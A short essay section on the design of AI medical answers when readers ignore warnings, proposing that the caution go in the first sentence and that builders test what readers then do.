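### If readers ignore the warnings

A reasonable objection is that people skip warnings, especially frightened people who have already found the answer they wanted. The research on labels partly supports this. Also, a warning that appears on nearly every answer may be good advice, but it can't help a reader tell a well-supported answer from a doubtful one. Newsday (2026) reports a study in the journal *BMJ Open* in which Google's Gemini advised users to consult a health professional in 88% of its answers and ChatGPT did so in 56%.

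The best reply is to make the answer safe for someone who reads only the first sentence. A system shouldn't recommend a toxic drug on weak evidence and then add that the study is a preprint. If the evidence doesn't meet the threshold, the first sentence should advise against the drug, and the reason can appear later in the label. In the Ebola answer, a man who stops reading after "Do not count on it" will still take precautions.

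This won't help someone who is determined to take the drug, or who copies one sentence from the third paragraph into a message to friends. It also gives the system more responsibility, because a reader who ignores the label relies entirely on the system's judgement of *p*. Builders should therefore test what people do after reading an answer. They could give doctors and members of the public the same evidence with the caution in the first sentence, in a label at the end or left out, then ask what treatment they would choose. The test should include strong preprints as well as weak ones, so that a warning doesn't count as a success if it makes people reject both.
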